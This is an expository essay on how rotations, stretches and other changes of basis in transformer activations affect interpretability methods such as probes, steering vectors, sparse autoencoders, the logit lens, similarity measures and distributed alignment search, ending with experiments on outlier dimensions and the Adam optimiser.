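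Suppose all the activations lie along a single line. If the line is the first axis, shuffling only reorders the numbers, so the largest variance doesn't fall and the method counts no components. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, the two columns become equal in size and perfectly correlated. Shuffling them separately removes the correlation, so the largest variance drops to roughly half and, with enough data, the method counts one component.

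Karasan tried this on five language models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion weights, applied five rotations to each, and checked that the outputs stayed the same. The component count was part of a score for whether a retrieved passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question. In the median comparison, rotation changed the count for 79% of passages and the final decision for 26%. Repeating the shuffles with a new random seed, without any rotation, changed none of 1,200 decisions. The counts usually changed only a little (by a median of 2, from a typical count of 39), so the changed decisions are the more worrying result. Two alternative scores, which use only dot products between activations, changed by less than one ten-millionth.

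Karasan also proves that a better shuffle would not solve the problem, because no reference built from the data alone can preserve the distribution of values in every coordinate, rotate with the data under every rotation, and remove the correlations.

### Probes, steering vectors and dictionaries

Steering vectors and linear probes are equivariant, meaning that they rotate along with the activations. A steering vector v is a direction that researchers add to the stream to change a model's behaviour. They often compute it by subtracting the average activation on one set of prompts from the average on another. In the rotated model, the same subtraction gives vQ, and adding it has the same effect because xQ + vQ = (x + v)Q. A linear probe with weights w computes the score xw. The matching probe in the rotated model has weights Qᵀw and gives the same score, since xQ·Qᵀw = xw.

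Steering vectors and probes are different kinds of object, though they are easy to confuse because a rotation changes their coordinates in the same way. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show that under a general invertible map A, a steering vector v becomes vA but a probe w becomes A⁻¹w. If both start as (1, 1) and A doubles the first axis, the steering vector becomes (2, 1) and the probe becomes (0.5, 1). Both still work exactly as before, but the cosine of the angle between them drops from 1 to 0.8. Yao and colleagues point to published work that compares probes with steering vectors by cosine, or adds probe weights to the residual stream as if they were steering vectors. They don't call this an error, but it assumes a particular notion of length and angle, which the researchers should state.

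Someone who has only the scrambled model would train a new probe rather than convert an old one. Many probes are trained with a penalty on the sum of their squared weights, and a rotation preserves that sum. The best probe in the new basis is therefore the converted old probe, Qᵀw, with the same accuracy. Stretching changes the penalty and can change which probe is best. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours probes that use few coordinates, so even a rotation can change the result.

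Principal components also rotate with the stream and keep their variances. If C is the covariance matrix of the activations, the rotated model's covariance matrix is QᵀCQ. Stretching can change the order of the components as well as distort them. Suppose the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Tripling the activations along the second axis raises their variance to 9, so the leading component switches from the first axis to the second. Yao and colleagues note that a difference of averages avoids this problem because computing it doesn't require comparing lengths.

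A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and a decoder, which adds up the corresponding directions. If a change of basis rotates the model's activations by Q, we can rotate every decoder direction by Q and apply Qᵀ before the encoder, and the activities stay the same. The reconstruction error rotates too, but its length does not change, so the rotated SAE has the same training loss. If the change of basis stretches the activations, we can still adjust the SAE to give the same activities, but its squared error changes, and training from scratch would probably favour a different dictionary.

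An SAE from the original model is useless on rotated activations unless it is adjusted for the rotation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs fail in the same way when transferred between independently trained models, and that a fitted rotation largely fixes the problem.

### Anchors

To interpret a direction in a scrambled model, an observer needs an anchor, which is anything whose meaning is known in the scrambled basis. The model's weights supply thousands of anchors. The rotated embedding matrix EQ has one row for each token, so its row for "Mary" is the vector for "Mary" in the scrambled basis. The rotated output matrix QᵀU shows which tokens each direction makes more likely.

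The logit lens still works because the rotations of the stream and the output matrix cancel, as they do at the end of the model. The observer has to use the scrambled model's output matrix, as the small example shows. Let the stream be (3, 4) again, and let the output vectors be (1, 2) for "Mary" and (−2, 2) for "John".

| Stream | Output vectors | Score for "Mary" | Score for "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
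| original (3, 4) | original (1, 2) and (−2, 2) | 11 | 2 |
| rotated (−1.4, 4.8) | rotated (−1, 2) and (−2.8, −0.4) | 11 | 2 |
| rotated (−1.4, 4.8) | original (1, 2) and (−2, 2) | 8.2 | 12.4 |

In the mismatched reading, which compares the rotated stream with unrotated output vectors, the wrong name scores highest. Such readings are close to noise in 768 dimensions, because the cosine between the rotated stream and any fixed output vector averages zero over random rotations, with a typical size of 1/√768, or about 0.04.

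More elaborate lenses follow the same rule. *MicroLens* (2026) describes the Jacobian lens, which uses a matrix J of average derivatives to estimate how a small change at one layer affects the final layer. In the rotated model, J becomes QᵀJQ, and the reading is xQ·QᵀJQ·QᵀU = xJU, as before. A tuned lens trained on rotated activations could also work with the original output matrix, because its learned correction can include Qᵀ.

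Measurements taken from J itself need more care. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) describes a test on the model Qwen3.5-9B that doubled the size of the stream from layer 20 onwards without changing the function. No logit moved by more than 0.000014, but the average diagonal entry of J at layer 19 doubled. The test needed 32-bit arithmetic because rounding in a common 16-bit format caused a drift of about 3%, enough to make an exact invariance look approximate.

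Anchors also undermine the secrecy of the rotation. For an observer who has both the scrambled weights and the public original, every token gives a pair of vectors, e and eQ. In GPT-2 small, any 768 linearly independent pairs determine Q, and the vocabulary supplies far more than that. A Procrustes fit, which finds the orthogonal map that best aligns two sets of vectors, recovers Q from them directly. (If the owner converted LayerNorm to RMSNorm first, the observer has to repeat that step on the public copy.)

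An owner could respond by hiding the token labels too. The user's device would convert text to secret token numbers, and the host would receive a model whose vocabulary is in an unknown order. The host could no longer type in the sentence about John and Mary. The logit lens would return something like "token 20,113", and the host would have no labelled text to train a probe for plural words.

Much of the circuit analysis would still be possible, because attention weights, patching and ablation don't require words. The host could feed in random token numbers, repeat one of them, and see which heads attend from the second copy to the first. Those heads would be candidates for the duplicate-token heads in the names circuit. Discovering that some later heads copy names would be much harder, because the host would not know which tokens are names.

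The token labels may not stay secret for long either. Neither rotation nor renumbering changes the lengths of the embedding vectors, so someone with the public model could match many tokens by length alone, then settle close cases using dot products with tokens already matched. Renumbering the vocabulary also leaves GPT-2's position vectors unchanged, so they could serve as additional reference points. Without a public copy, the host would have to rely on weaker clues, such as how often each token appears.

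### Lengths, angles and similarity

Many studies measure how similar two activations are, or how similar two layers are across a set of prompts. Rotating the activations by Q does not affect these comparisons, because xQ(yQ)ᵀ = xyᵀ. Lengths, distances and cosine similarities follow from dot products, so they stay the same, and so do each vector's nearest neighbours.

For a table X with one row per token, the dot products between all pairs of rows form the Gram matrix XXᵀ. Karasan notes that two tables of the same size have the same Gram matrix exactly when one is a rotated copy of the other. The Gram matrix therefore contains everything about the activations that rotation cannot change. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (François and Ravera, 2026) proposes building transformers that work with such quantities directly, but does not test one.

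Stretching changes most of these measurements. The cosine between (3, 4) and (5, 0) is 0.6. Doubling the first coordinate gives (6, 4) and (10, 0), whose cosine is 0.83. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (Cain, 2026) measured the effect in two small image classifiers by inserting an invertible map before the last layer and multiplying its inverse into that layer's weights. The predictions stayed identical, but cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other.

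Cain also compared each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after, and found an average overlap score of 0.72 in both networks. The score is the number of neighbours the two lists share divided by the number that appear in either list, so 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten stayed the same. Cain overstates the change by reading the score as 28% of the neighbours changing.

A few measurements stay the same under any invertible linear map. One is the rank of a set of activations, which is the number of independent directions they span. Another is the correlation found by canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA takes a weighted sum of the coordinates in each of two sets of activations, with the weights chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. An invertible map changes those weights but not the correlation.

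*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) shows that a similarity measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear map cannot meaningfully compare representations that have more coordinates than there are data points. For example, if two tables each have 500 linearly independent rows (data points) and 768 columns (coordinates), some invertible linear map turns the first into the second. The measure must therefore treat them as identical, even if they come from unrelated models.

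Kornblith and colleagues propose centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead. After subtracting each column's average, its usual form is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale but responds to other stretches. In their tests it reliably matched up corresponding layers of networks trained from different starting points, which CCA did not.

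For the residual stream of a standard transformer, the change of basis that matters is rotation, but queries and keys inside a head can also be stretched without changing what the model computes. Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys with high cosine similarity to others. Stretching can change these similarities, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in two copies of a model that compute the same function. Rotary encoding does not prevent this, because each plane it rotates can still be scaled separately.

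Yao and colleagues suggest a replacement that depends only on attention scores. Let Ω be the average of qᵀq over the queries that the model actually produces. Then

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂) Ω (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ

is the average squared change in score when one key takes the place of the other. Any change of basis inside the head cancels.

Gradients with respect to a head's weights have a similar weakness. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) proves that when each component contains a pair of matrices that can be rescaled in opposite directions, rescaling them can put the components' raw gradient scores in any order. A ranking of heads by raw gradient size might therefore reflect only how scale is divided between the matrices in each pair.

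### Does ordinary cosine similarity mean anything?

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, question whether the ordinary cosine between two output vectors measures anything about meaning. Let λ be the final vector for a prompt and γ the output vector for a token, so that the token's logit is λγᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ with γA and every λ with λ(A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the logits unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two output vectors. Training depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that it determines them at best up to an invertible map (and a constant added to every γ, which the softmax ignores).

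This problem arises in practice when we fold normalisation gains into the output matrix. In the earlier example, the output vectors for "Mary" and "John", (1, 2) and (−2, 2), have a cosine of 0.32. If the final normalisation has gains of 2 and 1, folding them in changes the vectors to (2, 2) and (−4, 2) and their cosine to −0.32, although the model still computes the same function.

The argument covers only the last multiplication, though. Earlier in a standard transformer, each normalisation step divides by the ordinary length of the stream, so the computation depends on that length. But this doesn't show that the angle between two directions reflects how their meanings are related.

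Park and colleagues try to use meaning to choose an inner product (a rule for computing dot products, and hence lengths and angles). They describe a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male/female. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Male/female and English/French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal, so their dot product is zero.

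To find one, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept tells us nothing about its value on a separable one. They also assume that there are enough separable concepts to span the space. Let the columns of G be the directions of those concepts, and let C be the covariance matrix of the output vectors. If the inner product of a and b is aMbᵀ, then M must satisfy

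M⁻¹ = GGᵀ and GᵀC⁻¹G = D,

where D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries. The theory doesn't determine D. Park and colleagues set it to the identity for convenience, which gives M = C⁻¹ and the inner product aC⁻¹bᵀ.

This formula gives the same value after any invertible map A. Multiplying a, b and all the output vectors by A turns C into AᵀCA, and aA(AᵀCA)⁻¹Aᵀbᵀ = aC⁻¹bᵀ. Using the formula is equivalent to taking ordinary dot products after whitening, which stretches the space until the output vectors have equal variance in every direction.

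In the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2, most pairs among 27 concepts were nearly orthogonal under this inner product, while related concepts, such as those about verbs, formed visible clusters. The researchers also used it to turn concept directions into steering vectors. The most likely word after "Long live the" was "king", but adding enough of the male/female vector put "queen" first and pushed "king" out of the top five. Park and colleagues say they do not address the activations of intermediate layers, where most circuit analysis takes place.

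Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that the orthogonality is largely an artefact. Whitening pushes the output vectors apart, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway. In the 2,048-dimensional space of the model they tested, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.02. They found the same near-orthogonality between joy and sadness, which one would expect to be opposites, and between categories filled with random objects. They also found it after replacing the trained output matrix with random numbers.

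This seriously weakens near-orthogonality as evidence that the inner product captures meaning. It doesn't explain the clusters of related concepts or the steering results, and it doesn't affect the invariance. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also gives whitening some support. An SAE trained on an unwhitened output matrix found features with no coherent meaning, at least judging by the example words.

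Acharya and colleagues tested whether the particular directions in C matter. They used whitening to help map concept directions from one language to another, across 17 models and four language pairs, then repeated the test with fake covariance matrices that had the right variances but random directions. Whitening with the real matrices beat a plain Procrustes fit in 50.3% of cases, and whitening with the fake ones beat it in 51.0%. This counts against one proposed use of the causal inner product, but because both results were close to chance, the test could not show much about why whitening works where it does.

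An analyst studying a rotated model can ignore this dispute, because rotation preserves both ordinary cosines and the causal inner product. The dispute matters when someone compares models whose bases might differ by more than a rotation.

The table below gives the effect of each kind of map on the residual stream, with the weights adjusted to match. For a general invertible map A, the normalisation steps must also change to keep the model's function the same.

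| Measurement | Permutation | Rotation Q | General invertible map A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | same | same | same |
| Whole-vector patching, path patching, head ablation | same | same | same |
| Direct logit attribution | same | same | same |
| Logit lens with the scrambled output matrix | same | same | same |
| Logit lens with the original output matrix | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Steering vector v | reordered | vQ | vA |
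| Linear probe w | reordered | Qᵀw | A⁻¹w |
| Principal components | reordered | rotated, same variances | different components |
| SAE dictionary | reordered | rotated, same loss | mapped by A, different loss |
| Reading or ablating one coordinate | same, at a new index | different | different |
| List of outlier dimensions | same, with new indices | different | different |
| Length, distance, cosine, nearest neighbours, CKA | same | same | different |
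| Rank, CCA, causal inner product | same | same | same |

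## What an unchanged computational graph does not settle

Rotating GPT-2 small leaves its computational graph unchanged, but the graph shows only which components matter and where their outputs go, not what those outputs mean.

In the names circuit, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that makes the name movers attend less to "John". The graph represents this as an edge between two heads. The signal might mean "avoid John" or "avoid the first of the two names". Either meaning would give the same edge, and the same answer to a prompt that begins "When John and Mary went to the shops, John". To tell them apart, we could patch in the signal from a prompt that begins "When Bob and Alice went to the shops, Alice". If the signal is about position, it now means "avoid the second name", and the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". If it is about identity, it means "avoid Alice", which should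 not favor either name. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, note that the signal is mostly about position. The same experiment would work on a rotated copy of the model, so rotation doesn't make the question harder to answer.

### Several valid explanations of one network

A mechanistic explanation has two parts: where in the network the computation happens and what algorithm it follows. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the field's usual criteria single out one answer to either part.

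Researchers trained a small MLP, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit with all other neurons and connections deleted, and kept those that always gave the correct answer. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output matched the neuron's activity.

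The researchers found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 consistent readings each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even after values were swapped between inputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Algorithms for XOR can differ in the steps they take. For example, one algorithm could compute "A or B" and rule out "both", while another could compute "A without B" and "B without A" and accept either.

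As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four cases for an explanation to match, and circuits that differ by a single connection are counted separately. The names circuit had to fit many more prompts and interventions. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. The backup name movers are a reason for caution, since they show that more than one set of heads in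 GPT-2 small can do the same job.

Changing the basis neither causes nor removes this ambiguity. If we reorder the neurons of the XOR network, all 85 circuits remain, at new positions. A change of basis that preserves the network's function also preserves the whole set of candidate explanations, including the wrong ones.

### Searching for a variable in any basis

Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for one of its intermediate values, or causal variables, in a model's activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS because earlier methods assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. To find the variable, DAS learns an orthogonal matrix R.

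1. Run the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and record the vector at the same place in each run.
2. Multiply both vectors by R.
3. Replace a few chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
4. Multiply the result by Rᵀ to return to the model's own basis, and let the base run continue.
5. Compare the output with what the algorithm would give if the variable took its value from the source. Adjust R to make the two agree more often, and repeat with other pairs.

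The share of swaps on which the model and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the need for R with a two-neuron network that computes AND. The network rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees, adds the results, and outputs "true" if the sum is more than 1.8. The input (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the output is "true". The input (0, 1) becomes (−0.34, 0.94), which sums to 0.60, so the output is "false".

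Suppose the algorithm stores the two inputs separately. If we start with (0, 1) and take the first input from (1, 1), it should answer "true". The network does so if we undo the 20-degree rotation before the swap, because (0, 1) then becomes (1, 1). If we swap the first neuron without undoing the rotation, we get (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network answers "false". That result would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't store the inputs separately, because the variable for the first input doesn't lie along a neuron's axis.

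DAS suits rotated models for the same reason. If R works for a stream vector h, then QᵀR works for the rotated vector hQ, because hQ·QᵀR = hR. QᵀR is also orthogonal, so DAS can choose it. The best possible score is therefore the same in both models, and the researcher doesn't need to know Q. This would not be true after a stretch A, because the matching matrix A⁻¹R is usually not orthogonal. DAS also requires inputs where the researcher knows the variable's value, so hiding the token labels would be a much bigger obstacle than rotating the stream.

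In their main test, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects matched, meaning that the objects were the same within both pairs or different within both. DAS found a separate variable for each pair's comparison, with 100% accuracy. It also scored 100% on a language model that judged whether one sentence implied another. The variable there was supposed to record whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", but despite the perfect score, it turned out to consist of two separate representations of the words themselves.

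*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's Llama trained to follow instructions, by also learning how many coordinates each variable needs.

### When the map does the work

DAS allows only orthogonal maps, but the theory behind it, called causal abstraction, doesn't require this. An algorithm can count as a simplified description of a network if some reversible map makes the two agree under interventions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any reversible map will do, any algorithm for a task can be matched to any network, under five assumptions:

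- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- At every layer, different inputs give different hidden vectors.
- At every layer, each possible output has some hidden vector that would produce it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They prove that the second almost surely holds for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic, and they acknowledge that the third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large.

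Roughly, the proof works because a hidden vector identifies its input. The map can therefore carry out the algorithm itself, whether or not the network does. It recovers the input, computes the algorithm's output after the swap, and returns a vector that makes the rest of the network produce that output.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that could not do the task. The researchers used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps and applied them to four Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million weights. They tested the names task, with a proposed variable that recorded whether the two names appeared in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size.

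For the largest model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task around step 3,000. Orthogonal maps came close to a perfect score only at the end of training, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

The choice of map also affected where a variable seemed to be. On the same-or-different task, orthogonal maps were much less accurate at a small network's third layer than at earlier layers, which suggested the comparisons were no longer stored separately there. The drop disappeared with non-linear maps. An untrained version of the network scored over 80%.

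One reply is that a good map should work on inputs it was not trained on. When Sutter and colleagues tested this by using different names in the training and test prompts, the non-linear maps failed, which suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. Geiger, Harding and Icard build on this point in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). They compare the theorem to older philosophical arguments that, under a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. They accept the result and define implementation relative to a chosen class of maps. They argue that even a contrived map lets someone control the network, but that a good explanation must also predict what the network will do in new cases. For example, if a model has a general procedure for checking whether a price lies between two numbers, the explanation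 should still hold when the currency changes from dollars to lira.

I expect this test to catch many contrived maps, but the theorem shows only that a perfect score isn't sufficient evidence. It doesn't show that every non-linear map is contrived.

### Patches that create a variable

Even a linear method can give misleading results. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, stores it in three hidden neurons as (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second neuron's value plus the third's, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because its value doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't.

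If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, the hidden vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (3, 0, 3). Patching only the direction halfway between the first two axes changes the base vector to (2, 1, 1), so the output is 2·1 + 1 = 3. Replacing the third neuron's value with its source value would give the same output, but this patch leaves that neuron unchanged. The disconnected first neuron differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the dormant second neuron.

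Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the name-position signal among the MLP neurons of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to be important for the names task. Patching the whole MLP increased the average logit difference by 8%, but patching the direction DAS found reduced it by 47%. The MLP's output matrix has only 768 outputs, so it ignores at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of neuron activity. When the researchers removed the part of the direction that the matrix ignores, the reduction fell to 13.5%. By contrast, patching a direction that DAS found in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 141%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and the reduction was still 128% after a similar check.

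Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that which direction looks genuine in the toy network depends on the basis. If we rotate the hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes the first axis, the hidden vector is about (0.71x, 1.22x, 0). The output is 1.41 times the first entry plus 1.73 times the third, which is still x. The first axis now carries the signal, and the original third neuron looks like the illusion because it is a mixture of the disconnected second axis and the dormant third axis.

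The scramblings described earlier can't do this to the GPT-2 result. They can reorder MLP neurons but not mix them, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change which patterns of neuron activity the output matrix maps to zero. If hWₒᵤₜ is zero, hWₒᵤₜQ is zero too, so the check would give the same numbers on a rotated copy of the model.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include some of the developers of DAS, disputed the word "illusion" in a 2024 reply. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues argue that a representation can be faithful even if it lies partly in directions that later layers ignore. Méloux and colleagues report another argument from the reply, that the directions DAS finds are still useful for predicting and controlling a model. That is a good defence if the goal is control, but a weaker defence of a claim about what the MLP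 normally does, because patching the whole MLP did not have the effect that patching the single direction had.

*Parasite Features* shows that the problem can arise without ignored directions. A linear map can create an apparent variable just by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated one that changes the output. The researchers trained such a map on Pythia-1b to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the woman next to the counter are". The map succeeded, even though a competent model has no reason to use this rule.

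The map was a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect, but less consistently. The paper proves that general invertible maps can create these false variables, and proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

A more worrying example involved a plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. The same kind of map found this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, where rotations had failed. But when the researchers removed the two dimensions the map used, the model's accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the model did not rely on those dimensions to carry, since other components might have compensated.

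### Which maps count as a change of coordinates

Saying that a scrambled model has the same circuit in other coordinates is informative only if we first restrict which maps count as changes of coordinates. If every reversible map counted, an untrained Pythia model would contain the names algorithm too.

Even a description of a network that uses no coordinates depends on which maps it has to ignore. Consider a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix M. If we can apply any invertible linear maps A and B before and after it, then AMB can be any matrix with the same shape and rank as M, so only the rank is preserved. We could always choose A and B to make the layer look sparse, with few connections, so we would learn nothing from finding that it was sparse. If A and B must be rotations, they preserve all the singular values. If they must be permutations, they only rearrange the entries of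 M. Smooth non-linear maps preserve even less than linear ones, because near a typical point they preserve only the rank of the layer's derivative.

For a scrambled copy of a known model, the architecture settles the matter. The residual stream of a standard transformer allows rotations, and one rotation has to work for every prompt and every intervention. No one has to fit it to a particular task, so it cannot smuggle in the answer. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes the general principle: an algorithm that correctly describes a model also describes a re-expressed version of it. The paper adds that this correspondence doesn't by itself tell us where the model represents each variable. (People can also alter a model's computation, rather than just re-express it, so that monitors misread it.)

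No theorem determines which maps are right for finding a variable inside a single model or for comparing two unrelated models. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, and notes that even the map between a given pair of causal models may not be unique.

There are decent reasons to prefer linear maps. Attention heads and MLPs first multiply the normalised stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Linear methods have also worked on many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one step at a time) do have them. *Parasite Features* cites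 newer work suggesting that linear maps may miss some of what language models represent. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps because their scores tracked the model's learning, but say they cannot formally justify this intuition.

In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, the computer scientist John Hewitt rejects another common argument, that the residual stream is itself linear. The stream is a sum of what the layers write, but each layer's contribution depends non-linearly on what came before. Suppose the stream is a single number x and the next layer adds ReLU(x). Adding 1 to the stream before this layer raises the result by 2 if x is 1, but by 1 if x is −3. Hewitt points out that even a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same weak sense, because its current state is a sum of layer outputs in which the latest has weight one and all the others have weight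 zero.

Hewitt therefore thinks the logit lens and steering vectors should be judged by their results, and that the architecture gives no additional reason to trust them. He accepts that residual connections may help training produce models on which these tools work. His objection weakens one argument for using only linear maps in DAS, but it doesn't affect the equivalence between a model and its rotated copy, which doesn't require the layers to be linear.

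## Rotating trained models and training rotated ones

A transformer's architecture treats all coordinates of the residual stream alike, but in trained models some coordinates stand out. Tim Dettmers reported that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. If large features lay along random directions, they would be spread thinly over all the coordinates, so something must favour the axes in which the computer stores the numbers.

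In their 2023 paper on privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues tried to find out why a transformer's residual stream has a privileged basis. They rotated a trained transformer and checked that it still worked, then trained new ones with rotations built in.

### Outlier dimensions and kurtosis

The experiment used a language model with 200 million weights and 1,280 residual coordinates, and counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. Over a test batch of 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens each, 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer produced at least one outlier.

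The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so Elhage and colleagues also measured kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and rises when a few values are extreme. They treated the 1,280 coordinates of each token's vector as samples, computed their kurtosis, and averaged it over many tokens.

In a random basis, the kurtosis of the stream's coordinates should be 3. One can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from a normal distribution and rescaling the result. If each feature points in such a direction, each coordinate of the stream is a weighted sum of normally distributed numbers, so it is also normally distributed, and a normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If instead 1,279 coordinates are normally distributed and one is 20 times their typical size, the kurtosis is about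 74. A kurtosis above 3 therefore shows that the axes are special. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because the strengths of the features might happen to follow a normal distribution.

The kurtosis of the trained model's activations was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation. A permutation would have left it unchanged, since kurtosis depends on the values in a vector and not their order.

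### Does the model need its axes?

LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, because it depends slightly on the basis. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector, and retrained the model. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

Another suspected cause was rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding a small number to a large one loses part of the small one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that models keep large and small features in separate coordinates to avoid this loss. If so, rotating a trained model should damage it, because the rotation mixes large and small features.

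The researchers therefore generated random rotations and multiplied them into every matrix of the RMSNorm model that reads or writes the stream. The original model's test loss was about 3.02 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 5% for the correct next token. The rotations raised the loss slightly on average, but by much less than the usual difference between two models trained from different random seeds.

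This is good evidence that the invariance theorem holds in floating-point arithmetic, at least in a model of this size. It also shows that "privileged basis" describes a model's statistics, since the trained model has unusual axes but its predictions don't depend on keeping them.

### Training with rotations built in

Rounding could still matter during training, when the gradients (how the loss would change with each weight) also vary greatly in size. To test this, Elhage and colleagues trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer used the same rotation when it read the stream and the reverse rotation when it wrote back. In the "independent rotations" model, every read and every write had its own rotation. Neither change limits what a transformer can learn, because the weights next to a rotation can compensate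 for it.

Both models ended at essentially the same loss as an ordinary model, after small differences early in training. The kurtosis of the residual stream was almost exactly 3 in both.

In the shared-rotation model, the outliers were about as extreme as in the ordinary model when measured just after a layer had rotated its copy of the stream and before the MLP's first matrix. In exact arithmetic, the two models differ only in the coordinates used to store the stream. If rounding in the stream caused the outliers, they should have lined up with the stream's axes, but they lined up with the axes of the weights.

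With independent rotations, the layers had no common axes, and only small traces of outliers appeared, mostly in the early layers. A single layer seems to produce a weak preference, which becomes strong only when many layers share the same axes and reinforce each other.

The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the standard method for updating a language model's weights. Elhage and colleagues identify it as the cause only provisionally, because they ruled out other explanations but did not train the same model with a different optimiser.

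### Why Adam responds to a rotation

Plain gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, by a fixed multiple of the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient (m) and squared gradient (v). *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) gives the change in each weight as −ηm/√(v + ε), where η is the step size and ε is a small constant. A weight whose gradients are always small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always large.

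Suppose two weights have the gradient (3, 4) and the step size is 0.1. Gradient descent changes them by (−0.3, −0.4). If Adam's averages contain only this gradient, Adam changes them by (−0.1, −0.1). Rotating the axes with the earlier matrix Q, which has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), changes the gradient to (−1.4, 4.8).

| Method | Step in the original axes | Step in the rotated axes | The rotated step, converted back |
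|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−0.3, −0.4) | (0.14, −0.48) | (−0.3, −0.4) |
| Adam | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, −0.1) | (−0.02, −0.14) |

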